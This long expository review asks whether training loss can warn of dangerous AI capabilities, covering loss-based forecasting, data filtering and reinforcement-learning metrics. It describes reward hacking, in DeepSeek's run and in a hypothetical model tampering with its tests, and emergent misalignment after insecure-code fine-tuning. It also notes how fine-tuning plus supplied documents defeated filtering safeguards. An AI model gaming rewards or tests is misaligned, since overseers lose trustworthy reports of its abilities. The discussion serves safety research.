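The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.4 nats, yet the model now gets the question wrong, because that loss doesn't measure how probable each wrong answer is.

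In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. (Schaeffer also led the 2023 study that attributed many emergent abilities to how models were scored.) For each question, they calculated the correlation between the computing power used to train a model and the model's score.

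On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, scoring models by the log probability of the right answer, which is the negative of the loss, gave a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options reduced that share to about 40%. Switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, which some researchers had hoped would make progress easier to predict, didn't help, because it also depends on the wrong options.

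Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't tend to cancel out as random measurement errors do. A shift matters only if one of the wrong options is close to overtaking the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. This might work, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability on the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could forecast them accurately.

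How serious this is for safety depends on who is using the model. The later checkpoint in the table is more useful to an attacker who can check many attempts automatically, because they would need about seven tries on average to get the right answer instead of ten. It is less useful to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they will probably follow the model's first suggestion. Loss on correct answers is therefore a better guide to the danger from the first kind of user than from the second.

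### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Most tokens in a passage about a difficult subject are easy to predict without understanding it. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tried to learn which tokens are informative about an ability. They replace the ordinary average loss with a weighted sum,

C = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … ) / (number of characters)

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first token, w₁ is its weight, and so on. A small language model with 1.8 billion parameters reads the text and assigns the weights. The researchers keep this model fixed except for a final layer, which they adjust until the weighted loss predicts test scores as accurately as possible. They alternate between adjusting the weights and refitting the curve from weighted loss to score.

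The text consisted of only 550 examples from existing benchmarks. In one of them, several people repeatedly swap coloured balls and the reader has to work out who ends up with which ball. The method gave high weights to tokens that can be predicted only by keeping track of the swaps.

Ge and colleagues used more than 50 public models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They learned the weights from the smaller models, then predicted the scores of larger ones with 20 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors. BBH is a collection of reasoning problems, HellaSwag tests common sense, and CMMLU is a set of exam questions in Chinese.

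| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Average loss on all tokens | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weights made predictions much more accurate on five of the six benchmarks, but the plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag. Loss on correct answers did worst on every benchmark, although it had worked well for Qin and colleagues. This is probably because Qin and colleagues trained all their models on text from one collection, while these models come from companies that use different data. Ge and colleagues suggest that the training data affects how familiar a model is with the wording of the answers, regardless of its ability.

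They also trained two series of models themselves, on the same sources in different proportions, and predicted their scores with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. This was an easier test because they had included early checkpoints from both series when they learned the weights.

The method's main weakness as a warning system is that it uses test scores to determine how much weight to give each token. In every family, the smaller models could already do most of these tasks to some extent, but if no model has a dangerous ability yet, all the scores are at chance and provide no basis for setting the weights.

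### Writing new text for each field

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, argue that benchmark questions are a poor source of text because a model can become familiar with their format. They use language models to write new validation text about the same subjects, in four steps:

1. One model reads benchmark questions from a field and lists the concepts and kinds of reasoning they require.
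2. A search program finds related passages in a large collection of web pages.
3. Another model discards passages that have little to do with the concept.
4. The model from the first step rewrites the remaining passages as explanations, questions and worked solutions at different levels of difficulty.

The researchers did this for 16 benchmarks in six fields (general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, two kinds of programming, and reasoning) and produced about 86,000 texts. For each field, they then fitted a curve that predicts the average benchmark score from the loss on that field's texts. The mean squared error was 0.00151, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 percentage points. They appear to have measured this on the same models they used to fit the curves, so the error on a new model could be larger.

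To see whether the rewriting mattered, they compared three kinds of text for the knowledge benchmarks. The typical error was 8.5 percentage points using the original questions with their answers filled in, 4.8 using the web passages before rewriting, and 2.6 using the passages after rewriting.

In the experiment most relevant to an alarm, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on another trillion with a larger share of text written by other models. At the switch, the loss on held-out text similar to the training data jumped, but the model's abilities did not. The relationship between SuperValid loss and test scores stayed the same. An alarm based on SuperValid loss would therefore be less likely to go off just because a developer had changed the data.

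Sun and colleagues also tested Ge and colleagues' token weights on three models with different designs and training data. They learned the weights from two of the models, but the weighted loss still failed to track the scores when the training conditions changed. This is some evidence that the weights don't transfer as well as Ge and colleagues hoped, although Sun and colleagues tested very few models and have a competing method of their own.

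SuperValid measures loss per token with each model's own tokenizer, so losses are not strictly comparable across model families. A Qwen model wrote the texts, and other Qwen models may predict their style unusually well. The fields SuperValid covers come from existing benchmarks and do not include security. A developer could add security, but would need security tests to start from, and realistic texts about attacks or weapons would be dangerous if they leaked.

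### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict a new ability

Each of these curves requires some models that score above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) developed a way to predict when an ability will appear, using only models that don't have it yet. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher pre-training loss, and so in a weaker model. Using more examples made it appear at an even higher loss.

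They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pre-training loss, B is the score at chance level and E is the threshold at which scores begin to rise. They then assume that the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

To find k, α and C, they fine-tune many weak checkpoints on different numbers of examples and see which improve. Finally, they extend the formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without any fine-tuning.

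They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They made predictions from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone and checked those predictions against the larger models. When they used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to find out how early they could have predicted the threshold successfully. The table compares the computing power used to train the strongest checkpoint they needed with that used to train the first model to show the ability.

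| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead (computing power) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A fourfold lead would be valuable because a developer could in principle predict, about a quarter of the way through a run, an ability that the model would gain only at the very end. But an error of up to 0.1 nats is large. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about six times as much computing power if the developer increases model size and data in the best proportion. A prediction could therefore count as successful here and still be wrong by more than the lead it gives. Many of the predictions were much closer, but on GSM8K one failed even though another, made with weaker checkpoints,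 had succeeded.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved fewer than 0.2% of these problems. After fine-tuning these models, the researchers predicted that the ability would appear in a LLaMA 2 model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The prediction is untested because they had no LLaMA 2 model that large.

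To use this method for a dangerous ability, a developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and train models to do it. The fine-tuned models might themselves be dangerous, so the work would need strict security. Their performance would also be useful evidence. If a checkpoint gains a dangerous ability after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, anyone who obtains its weights can give it that ability, even if the original model shows no sign of it.

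Snell and colleagues also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might bring forward a change that would have happened later in pre-training, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They warn that their formula may not apply to models with a very different architecture or training method.

### Checking that a model is ignorant

Loss on selected text can also help confirm that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text, left certain viral genomes out of its training data as a precaution. They then tested the model on such genomes and found that it still predicted them poorly. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) later used viral sequences to test Evo 2 on material unlike its training data.

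For a language model, the equivalent is to remove documents about dangerous subjects before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all of them, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the milder version, during the last part of training, they put back the flagged documents that a small language model judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

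The models' knowledge was measured with test questions rather than loss. The questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. The filtered models did badly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability, so general performance alone could not have shown which models had the knowledge.

The effects of filtering were also hard to undo. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, across 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker had much more text and computing power.

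*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict data filtering as the most durable safeguard so far for models whose weights are public. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after pre-training. The study itself covers protein models, and it estimates the resources an attacker would need to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning on the data the developer left out. This is a sensible way to assess a model's ignorance, because filtering makes the missing knowledge hard to restore but not impossible.

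A high loss on dangerous text can also be misleading because a model may still be able to use dangerous information given to it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this, for example when a search tool supplied the information. Loss on isolated passages measures what a model has stored in its weights, but a user who already has the relevant documents may only need a model that can understand them. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying documents.

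### What selected text leaves out

Measuring loss only on text about biology and computer security is unlikely to reveal that a model is getting better at manipulating people. Ge and colleagues found that more varied text improved their predictions, but every text set still reflects what its makers thought to include. A developer could track losses on thousands of subjects and investigate any that fell unusually fast. With that many subjects, some losses would fall unusually fast by chance, and someone would have to work out whether each drop mattered.

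Long tasks that require tools are also hard to represent as text. Suppose a security expert records every command used to break into a practice network. A developer can measure how well a model predicts each command, given the expert's previous ones. But when the model attempts the task, it has to continue from its own commands, including the wrong ones, and the expert's record may contain no examples of recovering from those mistakes. A network can also usually be broken into in several ways, and a model that would use a different one could have a high loss on the expert's commands. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

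Finally, the test text may leak into the training data. The model can then memorise it, which lowers the loss without any gain in ability. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that one of their five model families, INCITE, behaved slightly differently from the others, and speculated that its training data contained benchmark questions. Leaks could raise a false alarm, or make later progress harder to see because the loss on memorised text is already low.

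Rewriting passages, as SuperValid does, makes exact copies less likely, but the facts and arguments may still come from web pages in the model's training data. The safest option is to collect the training data first, then write new text and keep it private. This is expensive, and developers have to repeat it if the text becomes public.

### A proposal to make abilities grow more gradually

All of these methods leave training as it is and try to measure it better. *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, a post on an online forum about AI alignment, proposes changing the training itself so that abilities appear less suddenly. The idea is to sort training examples into groups that need the same ability, such as arithmetic problems or reading a certain data format. The model then minimises

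L = ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + ℓ₃² + …

where each term is the square of the average loss on one group. Squaring gives more weight to whatever the model does worst. Suppose that the loss is 4 on arithmetic and 1 on poetry. Lowering the loss on arithmetic by 0.1 reduces the total by 0.79, while the same improvement on poetry reduces it by only 0.19. The model therefore has little incentive to perfect its poetry while it still can't multiply, and its abilities should develop at similar rates. If this worked, a developer could also learn more from each test, because a model's performance on one task would say something about its performance on others.

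Sorting examples by hand, like choosing test text, requires someone to foresee which abilities matter. The post suggests grouping examples automatically by how they would change the model's weights, much as Michaud and colleagues did to find their quanta. But there is no principled way to choose the number of groups. Narrow abilities could still appear suddenly inside a broad group if there are too few groups, while too many would make each group's task so narrow that grouping would lose its benefit.

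Squaring also has a drawback that the post doesn't discuss. Some text, such as lists of random passwords, is impossible to predict well, so its loss would stay high however much the model learned. Squaring could therefore waste much of the model's training on such text.

In the comments, one reader objected that abilities are not independent. Training on one task often improves others, so a new ability can appear suddenly even if every group improves gradually. The author thought this was unlikely for simple combinations. If a task consists of two steps and the model gets steadily better at both, its success on the whole task should rise only a little more sharply than its success on either step.

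The reader's more serious objection was that regrouping the data could change which abilities a model learns. He cited 2022 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which models learned to use examples in their prompts only when the training data had certain properties, including items that appear in clusters and many rare categories. Ordinary language has these properties, and a training method that evened them out might produce a model that can't learn from its prompt at all. The reader guessed that such a model would quickly gain the missing ability if someone later fine-tuned it on ordinary text. A developer who believed the model was safe might then release its weights, and the first user to fine-tune it could unlock a dangerous ability.

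The *Deep Ignorance* results don't settle whether that guess is right, because O'Brien and colleagues removed the dangerous text, whereas grouped loss would leave it in and change only how strongly the model learns from it. The post reports no experiments, and after the discussion its author called the approach brittle and thought it would probably reduce performance too much for competing developers to adopt.

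## What loss shows during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model's training continues after the pre-training loss curve ends. In fine-tuning, the loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the number called the loss doesn't measure prediction, and it can stay near zero while the model's success rate increases several times over.

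### Fine-tuning loss measures imitation

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The largest fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, according to a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used for pre-training. After this stage, the model scored 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, up from 25.6%.

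When fine-tuning loss falls, the model is getting better at predicting the example answers. It may be learning the subject, or only how the answers are written. DeepSeek trained on its examples two or three times, so some of the fall in training loss could come from memorisation.

An earlier fine-tuning stage shows that a model's style can improve without a matching improvement in ability. DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand solutions rewritten in a conversational first-person style. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone (71.7% against 46.6% on one test). But it did worse on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students (59.0% against 77.9%). Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples.

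### Why the loss in reinforcement learning stays near zero

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scorer rewards the good ones. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows for each question:

1. The model writes a group of answers (16 in DeepSeek's runs).
2. The scorer gives each answer a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
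3. Each answer gets an advantage, A, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Leaving out a penalty and a limit on the size of each change, the loss for a group of G answers is

loss = −(ρ₁A₁ + ρ₂A₂ + … ) / G

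where ρ₁ is the probability that the model now gives the first answer, divided by the probability it gave that answer when it wrote it. At the start of an update the weights haven't changed, so every ρ is 1. The loss is then minus the average advantage, which is always zero because the third step subtracts the average.

The table compares two groups of four answers.

| | One correct | Three correct |
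|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 25% | 75% |
| Advantage of each correct answer | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Sum of advantages | 0 | 0 |
| Loss at the start of the update | 0 | 0 |

The model still learns, because training follows the slope of the loss and not its value. Suppose that a single adjustable number, z, sets the model's probability of answering correctly, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Raising z slightly increases the log probability of a correct answer at a rate of 1 − p and reduces that of a wrong answer at a rate of p. In the first group, the slope pushing z upwards is

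(1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.43

In this simple model the slope is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The slope is 0.43 both for a group with a 25% success rate and for one with a 75% success rate, so a developer who looked at the slope instead of the loss still couldn't tell them apart.

If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The loss can therefore be zero at any success rate from 0% to 100%.

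In practice the loss moves a little, mostly for reasons unrelated to ability. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches. The weights changed after each batch, so ρ was no longer exactly 1 for the later batches.

DeepSeek also added a small penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. It replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which resets the penalty to zero. Each reset suddenly lowers the loss, even though the model hasn't changed.

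The loss also depends on how developers average it. If they average over tokens instead of answers, long answers count for more. Suppose one answer in four is correct and has 1,000 tokens, while the three wrong answers have 3,000 each. The loss then starts at 0.35. If the correct answer has 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 1,000 each, the loss starts at −0.58, even though the success rate is still 25%.

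### What developers watch instead

Developers track the average reward, the success rate on test problems and the length of the model's answers. All three are better indicators of ability than the loss, but each can be misleading.

The reward measures whatever the scorer checks. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. A model can raise that reward by learning to use the tags.

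The problem is worse when the scorer is a model. DeepSeek trained one to judge how helpful answers were, and *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which this reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming competition problems fell. The model had learned to raise its reward at the expense of reasoning, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek responded by using such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

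Reward hacking can also conceal an ability. A model that learned to alter the tests that score its code would earn a perfect reward without writing working programs. A developer who looked only at the reward would overestimate the model's programming ability and not notice that it had learned to tamper with its tests.

Success rates on held-out problems are less likely to mislead, but averaging them across difficulty levels can obscure where a model is improving. On a standard set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% on the easier levels and stayed there, while its success rate on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the training run.

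Answer length tends to grow as a model learns to reason for longer. R1-Zero's answers lengthened throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe a sudden rise in its use as an "aha moment". However, at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length jumped as a result. This change may also explain part of the late rise in "wait". Longer answers aren't always better, since R1 sometimes reasons excessively about simple questions.

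### Forecasting the success rate

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. These steps included no further pre-training, so a developer who relied on pre-training loss would have seen the same value before and after the improvement.

Gains like this can be predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted success rates with an S-shaped curve,

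R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computing power used so far, R is the success rate, R₀ is its starting level and A is the ceiling that it approaches. At C = C_mid, the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model makes 9% of its gain by a tenth of C_mid and 91% by ten times C_mid.

In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate over the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

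For a warning system, this is better than a forecast of loss because it predicts success directly. But it applies to one model, one training set and one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues also left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the curves less stable.

The ceiling also depends on technical details that seem to have little to do with ability. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the predicted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some training methods looked better than others early on but had lower ceilings. If a developer improves the method partway through a run, the earlier forecast no longer applies.

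*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a similar S-shaped curve from a mathematical model of how training shifts a language model between problem-solving strategies. In that analysis, the ceiling of the fitted curve may differ from the reward the language model would eventually reach. A fitted ceiling of 0.6 therefore does not prove that the model will never do better than 60%.

### Flat stretches and sudden success

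A smooth average curve can also include tasks on which the model goes from failure to success within a few steps. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using a benchmark called DELTA. (They are not the team that developed SuperValid.) They wanted problems that no model could have seen in pre-training, so they turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new programming language and wrote their own puzzles for it.

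In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepts robots carrying a particular sequence of coloured tape. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because every answer was wrong, so every advantage was zero.

The researchers then trained the model in two stages:

- First they rewarded it for the share of tests that each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
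- Then they rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving the whole family.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, by analogy with the delayed learning in small networks. The analogy is loose, because the model failed for a long time before learning and hadn't memorised a training set first.

Part of the delay comes from the training method. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 answers. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model writes a correct program about once every 13 steps. At 1%, it writes nearly eight per step, and each one makes further successes more likely. In the simple model above, with large groups of answers, going from 0.01% to 1% takes about seven times as long as going from 1% to 90%. With groups of only 16, the early stage takes even longer, because most groups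 contain no correct answer. So a flat line followed by a jump doesn't prove that something changed suddenly inside the model, although Sun and colleagues think that their model discovered the key strategy at that point.

This explanation also suggests an early warning. A rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.5% would be invisible on an ordinary plot, but a developer who counted successes over many steps could detect it well before the jump. Because the rise would barely show in an average over all tasks, Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a model has never solved. This is easy because the scorer already records the result of every attempt.

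Nobody can yet predict which tasks will have such a jump. With the two-stage method, the success rate on a harder family of the same puzzles stayed at zero throughout. Practice on easier puzzles helped only if they were the right kind. Training on a family that involved matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but training on a similarly difficult family based on comparing numbers did not.

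Training can also produce abilities on tasks that the developer never rewarded. In a second experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, and its success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. Afterwards, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training. On motions that required a new kind of solution, its success rate stayed near zero.

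### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

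The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and questions about images.

Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test. After training, it has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

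| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with 1 attempt | 2% | 45% |
| Solved with 256 attempts | 99% | 50% |

A model can guess the right answer despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved only rarely on one benchmark, at least one of its solutions had correct reasoning. They also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the base model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

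Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says something similar about R1 in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*: if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. The base model may have had a head start, because DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

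The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Sun and colleagues, whose base model failed in all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles but solved every puzzle after training. ProRL, an earlier project, had also reported gains on puzzles that its base model did badly on. The argument continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

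The two sides disagree less than they seem to. No successes in 12,800 attempts is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%, so the ability may have been extremely rare rather than absent. Yue and colleagues also accept that even random typing would eventually produce a solution. The important difference is that the base model solved most of the problems they tested in a realistic number of attempts, but didn't solve the new puzzles.

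For safety, making an ability reliable can be as serious as creating one, especially if attackers can't check many attempts cheaply.

The dispute affects how early a developer can get a warning. If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for a dangerous task, a developer could test the base model with many attempts, or measure its loss on correct solutions, before reinforcement learning begins. A low loss would mean that training could probably make those solutions common. A high loss would be weaker evidence of safety, because Sun and colleagues have shown that training can sometimes succeed even when the model starts with almost no success at the task. The developer would still have to test throughout training.

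It is also unclear how far the earlier results apply to newer models. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much computing power for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3's reinforcement learning as for o1's. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that more training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might produce abilities beyond those of the base model.

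### Fine-tuning that changes what a model tends to do

Later training can also make a model dangerous without adding any ability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

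That comparison shows a problem with using loss as a warning. In both cases the model was learning to produce insecure code, and a low loss would mean only that it had learned to predict that code.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies of when the change happens. Turner and colleagues used a minimal form of fine-tuning, in which most of the model stays frozen and training adds only a very simple change to its weights. They found that the model learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the behaviour changed considerably later than a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights.

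In the simplest form of training, each step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the square of the gradient norm, so the loss falls fastest near the peak in the gradient norm. The behaviour changed after that peak, so the loss was probably not falling unusually fast at the time. This is an inference from the gradient, not a measurement of the loss, and modern training methods rescale the gradient in ways that weaken the connection between the gradient norm and the fall in loss.

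The gradient norm might therefore give some warning at the moment of the change, when the loss gives none. But a peak in the norm shows only that the model is learning something quickly, which could be a harmless skill. The developer would still have to question the model about unrelated subjects to find out how its behaviour had changed.

Emergent misalignment changes a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. GPT-4o could presumably write insecure code and hostile remarks before fine-tuning, which made it more likely to do so. A capability evaluation might give the same result before and after fine-tuning, so developers need separate tests of how a model tends to behave.

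### How pre-training affects later stages

Loss at the end of pre-training does not reliably predict how well a model will learn afterwards. In 2025, Springer and colleagues compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They argue that long pre-training makes a model's weights more sensitive, so later changes to them do more damage to what the model has already learned.

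The weight-decay experiments by Han and colleagues support the same conclusion. In four of their five groups of models, the weight decay that gave the lowest pre-training loss was weaker than the one that gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For two of the Llama models, for example, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest pre-training loss, while 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

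Stronger weight decay also helped with fine-tuning that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, so a model that is easier to make dangerous may also be easier to train for safety.

### Gains without any training

Some gains require no training, so training loss can't reflect them. When R1-Zero answered each AIME problem 16 times and the researchers took its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works when a model's mistakes vary. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer usually wins. If it makes the same mistake half the time, voting makes the result worse.

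Letting a model reason for longer can have a similar effect. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, found that the early reasoning models o1 and o3 scored higher on its first benchmark when they used more computing power to answer. Each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of points. A test that allows little computing power can therefore underestimate what the same model would do for someone who uses more.

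The wording of the prompt also affects test results. Worked examples helped many earlier models but consistently made R1 perform worse, so an evaluation that included them would have understated R1's abilities.

Tools can extend a model's abilities in the same way. R1 couldn't use search engines or calculators when DeepSeek released it, and experts with web access did better than R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek expected web access to improve R1's score substantially. An evaluation done without tools may therefore understate what a model can do once a user connects it to a search engine.

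## Records of large training runs: predicted curves, sudden drops and surprises

Developers can forecast pre-training loss much more accurately than they can forecast what a model will do with better prompts or tools. They often know roughly what a large run's loss should be, so an unexpected fall should be noticeable. But sudden falls have many ordinary causes, and models have gained surprising abilities while their loss followed the forecast.

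### Forecasting GPT-4's loss and abilities

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from much smaller models that it had trained in the same way. None of them had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the researchers fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is computing power and c is the loss that would remain however much of it they used. The constant b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. The forecast used no results from the GPT-4 run itself.

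The researchers measured this loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI says the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this on a graph, but gives no figure for the error. The smallest models on the graph used about one ten-billionth of GPT-4's computing power, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

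Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss that training can still remove is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is computing power, if developers divide that power optimally between model size and data. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the removable loss by about 30%, and ten thousand times as much cuts it by about 75%. A forecast across that range is a serious test of the formula, although it covers only the final loss on one kind of text.

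OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. This time the small models had used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers assumed that

−average(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Suppose the left-hand side is 2.4 for a model with a thousandth of the final computing power, and halves with every tenfold increase. It will be 0.3 for the final model, so a typical pass rate rises from about 9% to about 74%.

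The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They recorded their predictions for GPT-4 before its training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise nobody can estimate the pass rate. Like the methods based on test scores, it doesn't work for abilities that smaller models lack entirely.

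OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. It is a task in which a model judges whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome depended on luck. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline, even with an accurate forecast of the loss.

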